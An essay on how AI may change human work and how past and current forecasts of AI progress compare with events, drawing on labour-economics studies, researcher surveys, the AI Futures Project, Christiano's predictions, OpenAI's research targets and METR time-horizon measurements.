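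Surveys of AI use indirectly test whether people use AI more for tasks that are easy to check. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked American workers which of their main tasks they used AI for. Four older scores of tasks' exposure to AI, including the 2018 one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, explained between 7% and 44% of the differences in use between tasks. Workers in computing jobs used AI heavily, as expected. But clerical workers used it less than the scores predicted, although their tasks are among the easiest to check. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules and modest technical skills may hold them back.

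The survey could miss the most complete cases of automation, because workers don't report using AI for tasks they no longer do. It also measures only the use of generative AI. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that exposure to earlier kinds of machine learning does not explain who uses generative AI, so a 2018 score may perform poorly because of its age.

Cost seems to matter at least as much as technical suitability. In *Beyond Exposure* (2026), Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues found that technical suitability, or "exposure", alone explained 14% of the differences in AI use between occupations. An index that also considered workers' productivity, their pay and the cost of using AI explained almost 60%. The comparison overstates the second index's advantage, because the researchers inferred the cost of using AI partly from how much people used it. In *AI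 and Scale* (2026), a model of computer vision attributes about 63% of the variation in AI's advantage between tasks to scale. Training a system to inspect one kind of biscuit costs much the same for one bakery as for a thousand, so people may keep doing even a perfectly checkable task if too few of them do it to justify the cost of training.

Checking a machine's work adds to the cost of using it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result, which includes the risk from errors nobody has noticed yet. On this account, people may keep doing a task whose results take years to judge, even if a machine can do it cheaply and well.

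The evidence about jobs is even weaker. Job advertisements have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of recent studies, cites one team that dates the start of the fall to before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and attributes it to rising interest rates. A study of American payrolls is more relevant to specifications. Forkast reports that the study matched tasks to the pay of 4.6 million workers and found that AI was lowering the value of some tasks, while design, evaluation, advice and writing specifications kept their value. Littman would have predicted this, though pay adjusts slowly and may not yet reflect what the newest models can do.

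### Work that did not exist in 1940

Autor has also studied what jobs people move into when machines take over their tasks. With Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, he compared successive editions of the census bureau's list of job titles to find when each title first appeared. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940. Tawil (2026) cites this figure in *The AI Labor Debate* as evidence that technology has always reshaped work. Some of the new titles, such as wind turbine technician, come directly from new technology, and others from new tastes.

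In a 2026 paper, the same four economists found that new work pays more because few people have the expertise it requires. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* adds that building factories during the Second World War seems to have moved local workers into new work.

These findings support part of Littman's reply that people stay valuable by changing the goals, since goals did change and people did most of the resulting work. But people may have got the new tasks only because machines could not do them yet. Until recently, engineers had to write a program or collect examples for each new task, which could take decades. A general AI model can attempt a new task as soon as somebody describes it.

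If 60% of jobs are replaced over 78 years, roughly 1.2% of the remaining old ones are replaced each year. At that rate, if machines took over every kind of work 30 years after it appeared, about 30% of work would always be too new for them. If they needed only two years, the share would be about 2%. These estimates are rough because job titles are a crude measure of tasks, and the share would be higher if AI also made new kinds of work appear faster. Still, a steady supply of new work is not enough to keep most people employed if machines learn it quickly. Deciding what new work is worth doing could remain a human role, but we can't tell from the historical data how many jobs that would provide.

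### The O-ring argument

People might also stay valuable because machines leave one essential task undone. The economist Michael Kremer developed the underlying theory in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal, or O-ring, whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his model, the value of a product depends on multiplying together the quality *q* of every task that goes into it:

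output = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × ... × *q*ₙ

Suppose a job has ten tasks, each done with a quality of 0.9, and its output is the product of those qualities, 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If machines raise nine of the tasks to 0.99, output rises to about 0.82. Raising the last task from 0.9 to 0.95 would have added about 0.02 to output before automation and adds about 0.05 after it. Automating the other nine tasks therefore makes the person who does the last one more than twice as important to the result, even if their skill stays the same.

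Carl Benedikt Frey argued against Good's "last invention" in the Taipei Times in 2026. He wrote that AI might greatly speed up early medical research, but a new drug helps nobody until it has passed clinical trials, won approval and gone into production. He expected people to move to the steps that remained slow. He also argued that a machine would have to outperform people who were using it.

The formula shows that the remaining task is valuable, but not how many people will be employed to do it. In an example from Tawil, a shop replaces four cashiers with four self-service tills and one supervisor. The supervisor matters more than any cashier did, but unless the shop sells a great deal more, three people are out of work. Gans (2026) found in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that keeping tasks together in one job can protect an expert while eliminating the job of the less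 expert worker who used to do the automated part.

A firm can also automate a step before any machine does it better than a person. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. One likely reason is that passing work to a person and back takes time, so a firm may accept a slightly worse result from the machine.

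Firms can also redesign work to avoid the difficult task. Frey and Osborne pointed out that electric lighting ended the lamplighter's job without any robot learning to carry a ladder and climb lamp posts. Someone who had asked only whether a machine could do the lamplighter's tasks would have concluded that the job was safe. Similarly, Amazon's warehouse robots avoided much of the problem of navigation by following stickers on the floor.

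## Expert surveys and forecasts

Some forecasts of machines doing human work are old enough to check. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, published four predictions in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They wrote that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

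Simon and Newell called a problem well-structured if people could describe it in numbers, state the goal as a quantity to maximise, and compute the answer with a known method. Most of a manager's important decisions fail at least one of these conditions, which makes them ill-structured. Simon and Newell thought computers would soon handle ill-structured problems too, by using rules of thumb as people do, and would eventually cope with as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Their evidence included their program Logic Theorist, which had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of a famous logic textbook.

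The chess prediction came true in 1997, about 29 years after the deadline, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. A year earlier, William McCune's program EQP had proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Whether that counts depends on how "discover" is interpreted, because a person had posed the question. By 2026 machines were clearly proving important theorems. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude that November.

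The music prediction is much harder to date because it never had a test that could settle it. In 1997 an audience in Oregon mistook a program's imitation of Bach for the real thing, but the audience was not a panel of critics, and critics still disagree about machine-made art. The psychology prediction failed, since most theories in that field are still statements in words or statistical models. The other two predictions, which had clear tests, came true about three decades late.

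In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that machines would be capable of doing any work that people can do within 20 years. The prediction was plainly false in 1985, and it is still false in 2026 if household work and the harder freelance projects count. Simon did not expect mass unemployment, because he thought people would keep the jobs in which machines outperformed them least.

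### Surveys of AI researchers

A single forecast may reflect the forecaster's enthusiasm, so AI Impacts has surveyed large numbers of researchers. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited, who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore any advantage that comes just from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury. It also told them to assume that nothing seriously disrupted scientific progress.

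Other respondents answered a question about the full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

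The researchers got these dates by fitting a curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves, and finding where the average crossed 50%. Respondents disagreed much more than the averages suggest. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

The forecasts in the last two columns are inconsistent. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in every occupation. The date for tasks should be no earlier than the date for occupations, yet in 2023 it was 69 years earlier. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the dates. "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", which reports the 2023 survey, notes the conflict and attributes it to the wording if both questions describe the same event.

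The order of the questions may explain some of the difference between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. People who were asked about all occupations had first considered four particular ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had difficult examples in mind. The phrase "every task" comes with no examples, and the tasks that come to mind most easily may be the ones with names and clear endings, like finding the shortest delivery route. An occupation name like "dispatcher" also brings to mind less clearly defined work, such as calming an angry driver or noticing that a customer's order makes no sense. If so, the respondents who were asked about tasks were mostly forecasting well-specified work, while those asked about occupations were also forecasting work that is harder to specify. Nobody has tested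 this explanation directly.

Experts' forecasts also depend on how researchers phrase the question. Some respondents gave the chance that the event would happen within a fixed number of years, and others gave the number of years until the chance reached a fixed level. Those given fixed years predicted later dates. An expert with a settled opinion would answer both questions consistently, so many respondents probably formed an opinion on the spot.

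The surveys are better evidence of how expert opinion changes than of when machines will reach a milestone. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, after ChatGPT surprised many people. The 2023 respondents also gave at least even odds that an AI system could download and fine-tune a language model by itself by 2028. Agents were doing that in PostTrainBench by March 2026. Most respondents had probably never worked as forecasters, though, and building a model is a different skill from predicting when someone will build a better one.

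### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes much more detailed forecasts. Its first, in April 2025, was a scenario in which coding agents speed up AI research in 2027 and superintelligence arrives by early 2028 (Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*). The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, mainly because the forecasters had become less confident that AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

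In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their forecast dates for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition is based on the AI's value to the company, so it covers whatever engineers do, including work that no test captures.

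Then METR reported that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and the group sharply revised its forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the November update, all its forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters also see a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

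These forecasts cover two quite different kinds of work. AI research includes a lot of programming and experiments with numerical results, though it also requires "research taste", the ability to guess which ideas are worth trying. White-collar work includes running a school, negotiating a contract and designing a house. The group's model treats the move from AI research to white-collar work as a further milestone of AI research. In the model, once machines are better than people at improving AI, they improve it until it can do everything else.

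Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, writes that people disagree most about the assumption that going from automated AI research to general ability would be easy. An excellent AI researcher might still need data on how schools or negotiations work, and collecting it could take years. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report doesn't show whether the step to general ability is easy. Someone who believed in October that AI would stop short of general ability has no reason to change their mind because Anthropic's benchmark scores rose faster.

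A few weeks after endorsing METR's result, Tadepalli came to doubt how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. According to one model Tadepalli cites, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. If the effects multiply, a measured speedup of 1.9 would leave a factor of about 1.5 for AI and all other causes. Tadepalli thinks some such effect is likely, because a sensible company would buy more computing power for experiments as soon as AI made its researchers more productive.

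It is unclear whether events are ahead of or behind the original scenario. Lifland calculated that, if METR is right, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam compared the scenario with OpenAI's records and found that, between June and October, the length of real research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the scenario predicts. Both findings can be true, because Lifland used the rate of progress on benchmarks and Naam used work that people delegated.

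### Christiano's predictions

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human comparisons, made the most alarming of the prominent forecasts. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an interview in which he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. By superintelligence, he meant systems much better than people at almost everything. He is on the board of the foundation that governs OpenAI but was speaking for himself.

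Christiano said he had changed his mind because of AI's recent performance on research in mathematics and computer science, and because of METR's recent report. Both concern work that is relatively easy to check. In a series of lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he expected AI to start automating AI research the way it had already automated mathematics. The comparison is weakest in how results are checked, because a proof is right or wrong, whereas a new training method may need an expensive experiment before anyone knows whether it works.

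Christiano also needs a reason to think that a system built by such research would be good at everything else. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports his view that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that leave people little chance of competing with it. Part of the case is that a superintelligence would learn well from real experience, so it could pick up a job as a talented newcomer does. This is possible, but the models in Epoch AI's study preferred their own drafts to better human work, which would be a weakness in someone new to a job.

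Christiano said in the lectures that no quantitative model or comparable set of past events can give the probability of an AI takeover, and that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence is surely subjective too. It is useful mainly because other people can see from it how seriously he takes the possibility. Someone who put the chance at one in 50 would be unlikely to recommend the measures he does, which include pausing some kinds of AI research.

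### OpenAI's target

OpenAI has set targets instead of publishing a probability. In October 2025 it said it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company might completely fail to meet them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target.

The company judged its own success, and "intern" is a loose standard. The agents could do many short research tasks alone, but they failed at more than half of those that would take a person two to four hours. The next goal, an automated researcher, is more demanding. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described it as a system that can carry out larger research projects autonomously. To do that, an agent would have to notice when a project is not making progress and choose a better one. In 2026, OpenAI's staff thought people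 were still better at picking promising directions, so meeting the target would require that to change within about 16 months.

OpenAI's target can also affect the outcome, since the company will spend money and assign people to meet it. This makes the target a better guide to what OpenAI will attempt than to what it will achieve. A machine that met the target would still only do AI research, so OpenAI could reach its goal on time even if the AI Futures Project were wrong about white-collar work.

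### The view that the gap is growing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree with these forecasters that advanced AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified results and how well it does on open-ended ones. Most tests of progress towards self-improving AI use easily verified tasks, so in their view those tests could show rapid progress while AI lagged far behind on open-ended work.

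In their own experiments, Kapoor and colleagues give frontier agents open-ended AI research to do. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This is good evidence that the agents were not yet competent researchers. It can't establish that the gap is growing, because that would require measuring both kinds of work at two different times. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the experiments with newer models.

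Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers a rough measurement for software engineering (SWE). The forecaster who wrote it had expected time horizons to be about four times as long on tasks that are easy and cheap to verify as on METR's usual tasks. The ratio turned out to be around 20 and might be more than 100. But time horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies were still a third to a half as long as METR's, and that gap did not seem to be growing quickly. Naam's estimates of this gap were much larger.

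Agents can keep improving at open-ended work even if the gap between it and checkable work grows. Suppose the time horizon for checkable tasks doubles every 3.6 months and the one for open-ended tasks doubles every six months. After a year, the first is about ten times as long as it was and the second is four times as long, so the ratio between them has grown by a factor of about 2.5. Kapoor and colleagues' claim is therefore compatible with machines eventually overtaking people at both kinds of task, and it mainly counts against forecasts that use one curve for all tasks.

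They also claim that people and organisations will set the pace at which AI changes society. Like Frey, they expect clinical trials to delay drugs that AI helps to find, but they therefore ask whether trials could safely be quicker, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations. Littman's claim is about what machines can do, so slow adoption can't refute it. But many people read forecasts of superintelligence as forecasts of changes in their own lives, and those changes could come much later than the machines, or happen differently in different countries.

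### Forecasts that were too cautious

Several recent forecasters have underestimated AI progress, unlike Simon, who overestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best AI models would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. Weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she explained why this forecast already looked far too low.

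Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. METR's collection contained 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. She thought agents had already passed 100 hours on extremely well-specified jobs, such as writing a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run.

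Her mistake was partly her choice of trend. In January the best model's horizon was about five hours. If it doubled every 212 days, as it had on average since 2019, it would reach about 16 hours after a year. A doubling time of 118 days, from more recent data, gives 43 hours, and the 3.5 months seen in 2025 alone gives 54. These three reasonable readings of the same chart differ by more than a factor of three after just one year. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours doesn't show which was best, because it comes from a new and harder set of tasks.

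Cotra was more accurate about the full automation of AI research, meaning that a company could dismiss its entire technical staff and slow down by only 25%. She had given this a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, no public evidence suggests that any company is close. She had said that the skills AI still lacked were research judgement and creativity.

Cotra also described how long, loosely defined projects might turn into short, well-defined ones. A project that takes a team several months usually consists of many pieces that each take a few weeks. If agents can do 80-hour tasks reliably, some could manage the project and hand out pieces to the rest. She doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project into pieces specified so clearly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

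Other forecasters were also surprised by how fast progress was. Christiano said the clearest error in his past predictions was expecting much slower progress. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That is at or below the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. These forecasters have since moved their dates earlier, and the AI Futures Project has changed direction twice in a year, so the next forecasts won't necessarily be too cautious.

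### Comparing the forecasts with events

The agreement among the late-2026 forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks because the forecasts are not fully independent. Mother Jones describes the people who fear extreme risks from AI as a small world in which most still expect such risks in a few years rather than a few months. Many of them revised their forecasts after reading the same heavily redacted report from METR.

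In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo puts the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%. Although these forecasts differ sharply, the outcome wouldn't prove much about which of them is the better forecaster. If it happens, Kokotajlo will have given it at least 2.5 times the probability Erdil did, and if it doesn't, Erdil will have given that result at least 1.6 times the probability Kokotajlo did (0.8 divided by at most 0.5).

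The most dramatic predictions, from the AI Futures Project and Christiano, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, though both want somebody to slow it. If AI companies or governments agree to a pause in 2027, it will be impossible to tell whether the forecasts were right.

Smaller predictions are more useful for comparing forecasters, because there can be many of them and they can be checked soon. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, which anyone could check by timing the robots.
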